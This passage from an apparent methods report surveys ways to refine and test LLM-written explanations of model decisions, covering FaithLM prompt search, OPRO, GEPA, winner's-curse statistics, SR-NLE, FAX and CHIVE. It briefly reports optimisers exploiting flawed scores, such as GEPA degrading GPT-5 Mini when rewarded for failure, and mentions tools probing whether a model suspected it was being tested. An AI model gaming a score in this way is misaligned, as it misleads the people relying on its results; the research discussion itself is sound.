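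For anyone else, a simulatability test is probably the best second measure, because it doesn't insert a contradiction into the target's input. A predictor would guess the target's answers to related questions, once with the explainer's first attempt and once with the explanation the loop returned. If the flip rate rose from 70% to 95% while the predictor did no better, the loop would have made the explanation better at passing the contrary test without revealing more about the target. The researcher would have to keep the predictor's results out of the trajectory and avoid using them to choose among explanations. Otherwise the second measure would become part of the search, and another 20 attempts could produce lucky results on it too.

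## Searching for a better explanation prompt

FaithLM's second algorithm refines the explanation trigger prompt instead of a single explanation, so any improvement carries over to later decisions. Each explanation also gets only one attempt at the contrary test, which removes the advantage of 20 tries. But the search tries dozens of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one, so luck can still inflate its score.

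### How the search works

The search starts from a prompt written by a person.

1. The explainer uses the prompt to write one explanation for each decision in a random sample.
2. Each explanation goes through the contrary test and scores 1 if the target's answer flips and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The prompt's score is the average over the sample, *S*ₚ = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ)/*n*. If 16 of 30 answers flip, the prompt scores 0.53.
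4. The prompt and its score join the trajectory, which here is a list of prompts instead of explanations.
5. The explainer reads the trajectory and writes a new prompt, which goes back to step 1.

After a fixed number of steps, the search returns the prompt with the highest score.

The scores are more useful here than in the loop for single explanations, where every failed attempt scores 0. A prompt can score anything from 0 to 1, so the explainer can see which wordings did better. In FaithLM's sample trajectory, a plain request for objective explanations scores 0.21. A request for only the key reasoning or assumptions that likely led to the response scores 0.53. (The 0.21 must be an average over several runs or an illustration, because 6 flips out of 30 make 0.20 and 7 make 0.23.)

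The sample contains no decisions, explanations or contraries, however. The explainer can see that one prompt beat another but has to guess why.

### Where the idea comes from

FaithLM took this design from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which calls it optimisation by prompting, or OPRO. Yang, Wang and colleagues used it to search for instructions that would help a model solve more problems. At each step, a language model read three example problems and the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, then wrote eight new instructions. On school maths problems, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L to 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step".

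Yang and colleagues also ran the control that the previous section recommended for explanations. They had the model write 50 instructions at once, without feedback, and none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test problems. The search had reached 76.3% by its fifth step, after about 40 candidates. Hiding the scores or leaving out the example problems made the search less effective.

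FaithLM's version gives the explainer less information than OPRO's. It also generates one new prompt per step, compared with OPRO's eight, and its sample trajectory includes no example problems. OPRO scored every instruction on the same set of about 260 maths problems, whereas FaithLM draws a new sample of 15 or 30 decisions at each step. A prompt can therefore score well because its sample happened to contain questions on which the target easily changes its answer.

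The scores also differ in how directly they measure the goal. OPRO scores an instruction by the model's accuracy, which is what the user wants to improve, whereas a trigger prompt's flip rate is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

### What changed in the wording

FaithLM lists three optimised prompts. The initial prompt told the explainer to give objective explanations whether or not the answer was right, and not to answer the question.

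| Dataset | What the optimised prompt asks for | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Clear, impartial reasoning from "the factual inputs", with the factual connections stated briefly | Assumptions |
| COPA | Only the key reasoning or assumptions that probably led the model to its response | Repeating the input, judging quality, personal views |
| TriviaQA | Concise, insightful explanations that connect the passage to the question | New information, opinions, repeating the question or answer |

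All three include an instruction to be brief, which the initial prompt lacked. Brevity could raise the score without making explanations more faithful, because a single short claim is easier to contradict completely than an explanation with several parts.

The COPA prompt requests assumptions, while the ECQA prompt rules them out. The COPA prompt is probably better, since a target's assumptions may be what a reader needs to know.

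The ECQA prompt has a more serious fault. It begins "Explain your reasoning" and never mentions another model, so an explainer that followed it literally would give its own reasons for the answer. The search selected this prompt for its high flip rate, which suggests that the score doesn't depend much on whether an explanation is about the target model.

Two of the prompts also contain the explainer's remarks about its own work. After two sentences of instructions, the ECQA prompt continues with "I tried distilling this down to" and a summary of those instructions. These remarks take up 43 of the prompt's 66 words. The COPA prompt has a similar passage, beginning "I have focused on providing clear, minimal guidelines", which makes up more than half of its text.

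The explainer has instructions to put a tag at the start and end of each new prompt it writes. Presumably the software saved the whole reply instead of only the text between the tags. The remarks outside the tags then became part of the prompt, and the explainer read them every time it explained a decision.

They may be harmless, but the prompt's score was measured with them included, so anyone who deletes them should score the prompt again. Small changes in wording had large effects on the scores of the older models that Yang and colleagues used. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%, but an instruction that combined the two scored only 49.4%.

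### Uneven curves and transfer

FaithLM plots the score of each new prompt for all three datasets. The curves generally rise, with several fluctuations, which are to be expected with samples of only 30. If two prompts are equally good and each flips about half the answers, their scores on separate samples of this size will typically differ by about 0.1.

The overall rise in scores is better evidence of improvement than any single peak. Each new prompt is scored on a new sample, so its score is as likely to be too low as too high, and these errors mostly cancel over ten or twenty steps. A sustained rise therefore suggests that the later prompts produce more flips.

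After the search, the researchers compared the optimised prompts with the initial one on test questions. With Claude-2 explaining Vicuna-7B, the optimised prompts scored higher on all three datasets, whether Claude-2 wrote a single explanation or also refined it in the loop.

The researchers then used the prompt from ECQA on Social-IQA, another set of commonsense questions, and the prompt from COPA on XCOPA, a multilingual version of COPA's questions about causes and effects. Both prompts beat the human-written one without further optimisation, but the new datasets are similar to the original ones. The target and explainer also stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether a prompt tuned on one target works for another.

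Prompts optimised for one model can also work on another, at least for tasks other than explanation. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimised prompts for the small model Qwen3 8B and then used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six tasks rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Explanation prompts might transfer less well, because the best way to explain a target model may depend on how that model tends to behave, whereas good advice for solving a maths problem applies to most models.

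### What a search costs

Each explanation takes three calls, as does each step of the loop for single explanations. The total number of calls for FaithLM is unclear because the paper gives conflicting settings. It gives the sample size as 30 decisions in two places and 15 in another. It gives the search length as 20 steps in one place and 50 in another, and a table of settings lists 50 for ECQA and 100 for the other two datasets.

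| Steps | Decisions per step | Explanations | Calls for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 15 | 750 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Writing the new prompts adds only one call per step. Collecting the target's original answers can add as many as 1,500 calls in a search with 50 steps and 30 decisions per step, unless the researcher has them on file.

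Refining one explanation for the full 20 steps takes about 60 calls, so a search of 4,500 calls uses as many as refining 75 explanations, or about 300 if the loop usually stops after five attempts. A landlord with a dozen disputed requests therefore has little reason to search for a prompt, but a company that explains thousands of decisions a month would soon save as many calls as the search used.

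### Why the best prompt looks too good

A score based on *n* yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the prompt's true flip rate. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, this is about 0.09. That would be tolerable for a single prompt, but the search picks the highest of 50 scores, and the highest score is likely to have had luck on its side.

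Even if all 50 prompts are equally good, with a true flip rate of 0.50, one will appear better than the rest, as the table shows.

| Decisions per prompt | Standard error | Average score of the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. In its simplest form, the genuine share is

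*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the spread of the prompts' true scores (their standard deviation) and *e* is the standard error. If the true flip rates average 0.50 with a spread of 0.05, and each prompt gets 30 decisions, the share is about 23%. The best of 50 prompts would then score about 0.73 on average, but its true rate would be about 0.55.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in searches where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. They scored every candidate instruction on the same items and checked the results on 600 others. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 scoring items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Larger samples made the scores more accurate. They also led to larger real gains on question sorting, but not on maths.

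The same experiments suggest that a long search may add little. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often better than the original, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace. FaithLM's initial prompt is longer than one sentence, so even the first rewrite may improve it less.

Drawing new decisions at every step, as FaithLM does, keeps the prompts from adapting to one particular sample, but a prompt can still get the highest score by luck. That score stays in the trajectory, so the explainer may imitate the prompt in later steps even though it was never especially good.

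### Checking the finalists

The remedy is to score the winning prompt on decisions that were not used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases the score, even if the model's weights never change.

FaithLM's comparison on test questions avoids this bias if the search didn't use those questions. The scores in the trajectory do have this bias, so a researcher shouldn't report the winning score from the search as the result.

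A careful check could have two rounds. In the first, the researcher scores the five best prompts on the same 100 new decisions and keeps the best. This is another selection, so if the five were equally good, the winner's score would still be about 0.06 too high. In the second round, the researcher therefore scores the winner and the initial prompt on 200 further decisions and reports the difference. The two rounds take about 2,700 calls, more than half as many as the search.

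Both prompts should get the same 200 decisions, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. If the two have different outcomes on 30% of the decisions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.30/200), or about 0.04. An improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 would then be fairly convincing, but one from 0.50 to 0.54 would not. Hu and Tang recommend a smaller check on 64 unused items, which removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

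Scoring the finalists more than once also helps, because the explainer and the target both give somewhat random output. Repetition shows how much a score varies when nothing has changed. It can't correct for an unusual sample of decisions, so extra calls are generally better used on new decisions than on a third or fourth repeat.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a more formal method, SIREN, which uses held-out data to evaluate the results of a prompt search. On a set of maths questions, its estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of the reference value at four search budgets.

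### Optimisers that use written feedback

OPRO's feedback is only a number. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) points out that other optimisers have a model state in words what is wrong with a prompt before rewriting it. Agrawal and colleagues' method, GEPA, develops this approach.

GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the inputs, reasoning and outputs. A language model reads this record along with the scores and any written feedback, such as a program's error message. It then identifies what went wrong and revises the prompt. If the revised prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

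GEPA also builds on prompts other than the one with the best average score. It keeps prompts that are best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes them redundant, and more often revises those that are best on many tasks. In a comparison on four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1. One explanation prompt might work well when the target model reacts to single words and another when it relies on general knowledge, and GEPA could develop both.

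GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that also selects worked examples, reached 58.7. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on held-out maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of this gain came from instructions about the expected format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The DeepSeek result comes from one optimisation run, and another might do better or worse.

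Prompts written this way tend to accumulate advice. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts for science and maths problems shifted from instructions on what to do towards instructions on how to do it, and roughly doubled in length.

For explanation prompts, this could be an advantage. An optimiser that read the target's answers to many repair requests might find that "today" affects them and add a line such as "Check whether the target is reacting to words about time". It couldn't learn this from FaithLM's list of prompts and scores. The added line would be a claim about how the target works in general, and the researcher would need to test it on new requests, because an explainer that reads it may attribute every decision to "today".

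A stronger optimiser is also better at exploiting a bad score. If GEPA had access to the contraries, and the target changed its answer whenever one mentioned another option, GEPA might write a prompt that encourages such contraries. Agrawal and colleagues showed how effective GEPA can be at optimising for a bad goal. When they rewarded it for making GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths, it added irrelevant trivia to the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

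Even with written feedback, a prompt can still score well by luck. Hu and Tang found that GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains by up to 26 points when the validation set had only 16 items. GEPA uses most of its budget on validation, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest smaller validation sets to save money, but the resulting scores could mislead anyone who relies on them.

No published study seems to have used GEPA to find prompts that produce more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues name this as future work. They also tried three wordings of their self-explanation prompt and found no significant difference in how much the explanations helped predictors. Three wordings are too few to rule out a better one, but the result suggests that wording alone may not matter much for current models. The 2026 version of FaithLM still refines both the prompt and the explanation, using its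 own contrary score.

### Whether to refine the prompt, the explanation or both

Refining the prompt makes most sense when the same target makes many similar decisions and the explanations share a fault, such as correcting the target or repeating its answer. It helps to read about 20 explanations first, because a person can often fix a shared fault by adding one sentence to the prompt, and then only has to compare two prompts instead of 50. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, prompts that a model wrote without any scoring did worse than a simple template.

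When only a few important decisions need explaining, it is better to refine the explanations one at a time and retest each one that passes. Refining individually also works well for unusual decisions, because a prompt that does well on average may fail on them.

When improving the prompt and refining individual explanations in a loop both seem worthwhile, the researcher should improve the prompt first. A better prompt produces better first attempts, so more explanations pass on the first try and fewer go through repeated tries, which can let a bad explanation pass by luck. The researcher can then use the loop only for explanations that fail and that somebody needs.

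Searching for a better prompt won't help much if the explainer lacks information about the target. Rewording can't supply missing information, such as the behaviour rules GPT-4 needed in the rescue-worker study, so it makes sense to add nearby cases to the prompt before optimising the rest of it. The prompt also needs retesting whenever the target changes, because its score was based on the old target's answers.

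## Refining through criticism, claim checks and experiments

A score of 0 indicates that an explanation failed, but not what to change. Written feedback can be more specific, for example by pointing out that the explanation ignores a word in the question. But feedback can make an explanation more faithful only if it contains information about the target. A critic given the same question and answer as the explainer has no more information about the target's reasons, so its comments will mostly make the text more convincing. Published methods range from feedback that doesn't depend on the target's behaviour at all to feedback based on a dozen or more experiments on one decision.

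### Self-criticism and lists of important words

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* presents SR-NLE, a method that uses one model for every role. The target model answers a question, explains its answer in about two sentences and then revises the explanation up to three times. Each prompt restates the answer, so the decision stays fixed while the explanation changes.

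The researchers tried two kinds of feedback. With self-criticism, the target comments on whether its explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. With a word list, the target receives the five input words that mattered most to its answer and an instruction to work them in naturally. The researchers found these words in three ways:

- They asked the target to rate the importance of each word.
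- They read the target's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier word as it writes the answer.
- They used integrated gradients, a technique that traces the answer back through the network's calculations.

Only the target's own ratings are available without access to its internals.

To judge the explanations, the researchers used an inserted-word test that Atanasova and colleagues had introduced in 2023.

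1. GPT-4o adds one random adjective or adverb to the question.
2. The target answers the altered question.
3. If the answer has changed, the added word must have influenced it. The target explains its new answer.
4. The explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't contain the added word.

The score is

Unfaithfulness = (explanations without the added word) / (altered questions whose answer changed)

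Suppose the target in the landlord example labels "The door squeaks" as routine but "The door suddenly squeaks" as urgent. An explanation of the urgent label fails the test if it leaves out "suddenly".

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and made 20 altered versions of each. The datasets were ECQA, ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) and e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The target models were versions of Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Between 2% and 15% of the insertions changed the answer, depending on model and dataset. The table shows unfaithfulness averaged over all models and datasets.

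| Feedback | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism | 54.81% | 50.64% | 48.57% | 47.58% |
| Word list from the target's own ratings | 54.81% | 39.01% | 37.47% | 37.23% |
| Word list from integrated gradients | 54.81% | 38.80% | 36.84% | 36.30% |
| Word list from attention weights | 54.81% | 38.48% | 36.58% | 36.02% |

With the attention lists, 16 of the 19 points of improvement came in the first round, so further rounds add little and sometimes make results worse. For example, Mistral's unfaithfulness on ECQA fell from 47.03% to 40.34% in the first round but rose to 42.03% by the third.

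Self-criticism was only slightly better than no feedback. Without feedback, the researchers had the target model write 20 explanations and kept the most typical one, which gave an unfaithfulness of 49.74%. Three rounds of self-criticism lowered that by only 2 percentage points.

### Does the inserted-word test reward listing words?

The word lists may help explanations pass the test without making them more accurate. The prompt lists five words for the target to include, and the test checks whether the explanation contains one specific word. If that word is on the list, the explanation will probably pass, even if it gives the word no role in the decision. For example, if the test looks for "suddenly", the explanation "A door that suddenly squeaks may have a broken hinge" passes, although it gives the hinge as the reason. An explanation that correctly cites the "abrupt" noise fails, because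 the test only matches the exact word.

An explanation that repeated the whole question would never fail. The researchers also found that unfaithfulness fell as the lists grew from one word to nine. They point out that length alone can't account for the results, since self-criticism produced much longer explanations and smaller gains. But a long explanation can still omit the added word, whereas a list of words from the question is likely to include it.

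Siegel and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. One of their measures correlates whether each added word changed the answer with whether the explanation mentions it, so an explainer that mentions every word gets no credit. The table applies the idea to two invented explainers and 1,000 added words, of which 100 changed the answer. The phi coefficient is a correlation for yes-or-no data, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

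| | Selective explainer | Wordy explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of words that changed the answer | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Mentions of words that changed nothing | 180 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Unfaithfulness in the inserted-word test | 40% | 10% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.28 | 0 |

The wordy explainer wins the inserted-word test easily, although it mentions 90% of all words whether they mattered or not.

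SR-NLE's results include only the inserted-word score. The fall from 54.81% to 36.02% shows that the explanations mention influential words more often, but they may also mention irrelevant words more often. Two useful controls would be a list of five random words from the question and a count of how often the explanations mention added words that changed nothing.

The lists from attention weights and gradients contain some information about the target, because they come from its internal calculations. The target's own ratings worked almost as well. The researchers take this as a sign that models can identify which words influenced them, but almost any sensible list of content words might have worked too.

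### A second model as critic

In Cross-Refine, the critic that supplies the comments and the suggested explanation is usually a different model from the writer. It first checks whether the explanation needs improvement. Wang and colleagues compared every pairing of Qwen2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B with Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model revises its text using only its own comments.

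The main scores measure how closely an explanation resembles a human-written one, so they don't test faithfulness. On ECQA, Cross-Refine did better than Self-Refine with almost every pairing of models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Qwen2 scored −0.68 and Llama 3 −0.59 with Self-Refine. Pairing the two in Cross-Refine gave scores of −0.30 and −0.37, depending on which model was the critic.

The same pairing did badly on HealthFC, a set of medical claims to check against documents. Alone, Qwen2 scored −0.25 and Llama 3 scored −0.33, but together they scored −0.83 and −0.76. Most other mixed pairs also did worse than Self-Refine, while all three models did better, some only slightly, when they acted as their own critic. Wang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack the medical knowledge to give useful advice.

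Bad advice from the critic matters because the writer tends to adopt it. In 22 of 27 combinations of models and dataset, the final explanation was more similar to the critic's suggestion than to the writer's first draft.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small user study with ten questions from ECQA and ten from HealthFC, in which two raters scored each explanation. On ECQA, Qwen2's average coherence rating rose from 3.15 out of 5 with Self-Refine to 4.40 when it acted as its own critic. Llama 3's rose from 2.80 to 4.50 with Mixtral as the critic. On HealthFC, pairs of different models again tended to do worse.

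The study also includes a yes-or-no rating called perceived faithfulness, but raters used it to judge whether the text contained invented or false information. A text can be free of errors and still give the wrong reason for a model's answer. The raters had no particular medical expertise, and they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.45 for ECQA and 0.39 for HealthFC). All 16 averages for perceived faithfulness are multiples of 0.25, which is unlikely for averages of 20 ratings, so they may be based on fewer.

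The main example, a question about where you would borrow coffee if you had none, shows a more basic problem. The writer chose "convenience store" and explained that choice. The critic objected that the writer had misunderstood borrowing, and the writer then corrected both the explanation and the answer. This helps get questions right, but it doesn't explain why the model originally chose the convenience store.

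Something similar happens in an example about putting flowers in a room with dirty gym socks. The first explanation is mostly about making the room prettier, but the revised one gives "smell good" as the choice. A researcher who wants to explain the original decision should therefore restate the target's answer in every prompt, as SR-NLE does, and discard any revision that supports a different answer. The instructions should also tell the critic not to judge the answer, since a critic looking for mistakes will naturally start there.

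### How quality changes over many rounds

More rounds of revision can make a text worse. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed one text through ten rounds. To explain a conventional model that predicted rice yields on a Japanese farm, Claude Sonnet 4 received a chart of the model's SHAP scores and wrote advice for farmers. In each later round, Claude wrote code for further analyses, read the results and revised the advice.

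Twelve crop scientists rated all 11 versions on seven criteria, including clarity and practicality, without knowing which round each came from. Fourteen language models did the same.

| Average rating out of 7 | First version | Highest | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

By round 10, the crop scientists thought the advice was worse than the first version. It had become long and abstract, and Claude had produced 93 charts over the ten rounds. Ratings for attention to costs kept rising until round 7, although the data contained no economic information, so Claude must have drawn the economics from general knowledge.

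Some of the early improvement has the same weakness. The first version recommended "shallow flooding" in hot periods, while the round 3 version recommended a depth of 3 to 5 cm in cool ones. The crop scientists rated the later version higher for being specific, but the farm's data doesn't include water depth. The ratings measure the quality of the advice, which can improve even as the advice moves further from what the yield model had learned.

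The language models gave higher ratings than the scientists on every criterion, but they ranked the rounds in a similar order. Claude Sonnet 4, which was judging its own work, was the least accurate judge. It came within one round of the scientists' favourite on only one of eight measures, while Gemini 3.0 Pro, the most accurate, did so on seven. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest using several language models to decide when to stop refining, after checking each against expert ratings.

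The evidence for stopping at round 3 is limited, because the study followed a single sequence of 11 texts. Another run might have peaked earlier or later. SR-NLE's results also suggest that most of the benefit comes early, though they are based on a very different measure.

### Checking one claim at a time

An explanation usually makes several claims, and a critic that comments on the whole text can easily miss a false one. The FAX method (Kim, Mun and colleagues, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, 2026) splits a draft into separate claims and tests them on the target model.

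1. The explainer lists the claims in its draft and notes what supports each one.
2. It picks out claims that rest on unreliable evidence, such as SHAP scores or its own general knowledge.
3. For each of these, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict the claim. A test changes the target's input and runs the target again.
4. It marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
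5. It rewrites the explanation, removing or correcting refuted claims and omitting or qualifying inconclusive ones.

The targets were three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. One program sought diamonds, another hoarded items and a third avoided attacking monsters. If a draft claims that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the explainer can remove the iron from the game and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the claim.

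To score an explanation, a language model used it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the program to check them. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over 41 questions about the programs.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without any tools | 0.14 |
| Tools and a draft, but no checking | 0.17 |
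| Tools, a draft and general reflection | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The most informative comparison is with general reflection, in which the explainer reconsidered and rewrote its draft but ran no tests. On identical drafts, reflection changed the score by −0.002, while FAX did better than reflection on 34 of the 41 questions. This is good evidence that the gain came from running the target model rather than from rewriting the draft. Fluency ratings could not have shown this difference, because they were between 0.96 and 0.99 for every method except the raw tool output.

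The size of the gain is harder to interpret. FAX tests claims by editing the situation and running the program, and the scoring works the same way. If FAX includes the result of an edit in its explanation, the scoring model may well predict that same result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explanations listing a few directly tested behaviours may get easier tests. They also didn't give the explainer without checks an equal number of extra program runs. Even with FAX, more than half the predictions were wrong.

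FAX was less useful on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. It scored 0.70, while a language model without tools scored 0.74 and guessing would score 0.50. The language model could apparently predict what a typical classifier would do. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71, while the language model fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

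Checking claims also uses more tokens (words or word fragments). FAX used about 38,700 per question, compared with 14,900 for the same process without checks.

The method should also work when the target is a language model, with the explainer editing the text instead of the game. In the landlord example, the draft contains the claim that the leak made the request urgent. To test this, the explainer could replace the leak with a squeaking door and keep the word "today". The target would still answer "urgent", which would count against the claim.

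As in the contrary test, a single change can mislead if the target has two reasons for its decision and either is enough. If a request mentions a leak and includes the word "today", and the target would call it urgent for either reason, removing only one leaves the decision unchanged. The explainer has to remove both together, or it will wrongly reject two true claims.

Some claims are about the world rather than the target, and these may have exact answers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used a model checker, a program that works through every possible situation in a small system and calculates exact probabilities. The systems included a walk across a slippery frozen lake with holes, a river-crossing puzzle and a simplified stock market.

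They tested three language models on the kinds of facts that explanations of an agent's decisions rely on, such as which action is best or whether the agent can still reach its goal. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, which is below the 51% that random answers passed. Questions about the worst action and about dead ends were among the hardest.

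Even 85% is not very high for an explanation that combines several such facts. If each of four claims independently had an 85% chance of being right, all four would be right only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). But the tests were weighted towards difficult cases, so ordinary explanations may be right more often.

Gross and Spieker call passing these tests a necessary condition for faithful explanations, since a model that misunderstands the environment can't explain decisions made in it. Passing is not sufficient, because the tests compare the explainer with the best possible behaviour and don't test why a particular agent acted as it did. For example, an explainer may know that moving right was the safest action on the lake, while the agent moved right because it always does.

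### Finding a cause by experiment

FAX starts with an explanation and tests it. An investigator can also start with a puzzling behaviour and run experiments until they find an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this with a four-step system called CHIVE.

1. The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
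2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a given answer shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target gives 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to each.
4. A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation. It checks, for example, that each edit changed only what the investigator intended.

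In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function multiplies a random fraction by the parameter "max", rounds down and adds the parameter "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, rounding down gives a number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. But Gemma put the range at 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers.

The investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, and Gemma's error then appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The error returned with the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied on the parameter names instead of doing the calculation. An explainer that saw only the script and the answer might reasonably have written that Gemma forgot the addition.

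This is much stronger evidence than a single flipped answer in FaithLM's contrary test. No edit gave Gemma a false statement or hinted at the correct range, and several edits pointed to the same cause. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the error rate fell by 83 percentage points, while the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of at most 13 points.

Other investigations found causes that would be hard to guess. One target turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

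Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured results of the experiments but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. An edit may change more than the investigator intended, and a different edit might have revealed another cause. When they prepared the results for further use, about 10% of the edits did not reproduce their effect, and in a separate check, about 10% had changed several things at once.

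An investigation costs about $1.90 with Claude Opus 4.6, not counting running the target. Five separate judgments account for $0.75 of this, and the researchers think one would probably be enough. With 10 to 15 edits, the target has to produce 300 to 450 new answers, compared with about 20 for a full run of FaithLM's score-only loop. An investigation is therefore too much for every repair request but reasonable for a disputed decision or a recurring fault.

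CHIVE's investigator ignores behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, because small changes in rare behaviour are hard to measure with batches of 30. CHIVE therefore can't explain a strange answer that the target almost never repeats.

### Reading the target's activations instead

Developers can also look inside the target. As a model processes text, it produces activations, large sets of numbers that represent what it is working with at each word. If tools could read the cause of a behaviour from these numbers, the experiments might be unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools:

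- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns the activations at a given point in the text into a written description.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into separate features, each with a short label.

A predictor received the target's conversation and a proposed edit from a CHIVE investigation, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on 1,294 edits. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random edit that caused a change that large than to a random edit that didn't, so guessing would score 0.50.

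| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3 8B, and with more tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

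The predictors did use the tools, but in one case a tool misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch and picked the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

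The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the conversation. It needed the link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the result. The test cases don't require these tools, because anyone who can run the target model can try the edit directly. Developers mostly use the tools where no clean experiment exists, for example to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The behaviours in those cases also tend to be more sophisticated, and the model may represent them more clearly. The researchers still don't find failure on simple cases encouraging for harder ones, and they recommend treating causal claims from such tools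 as only suggestive.

The tools in this test could also only read activations, because changing them and watching the effect would have come too close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

Supporters of such tools often argue that they are good for suggesting hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues asked two older Claude models to guess four causes, each from a description of the behaviour it produced. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder, who include three of the four researchers behind CHIVE, had found these causes with it. Both models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made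 the guesses easier. Still, a capable explainer can probably suggest the right cause fairly often, and it is harder to work out which of its suggestions is true.

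## Choosing the explainer: another model, the target itself or a trained model

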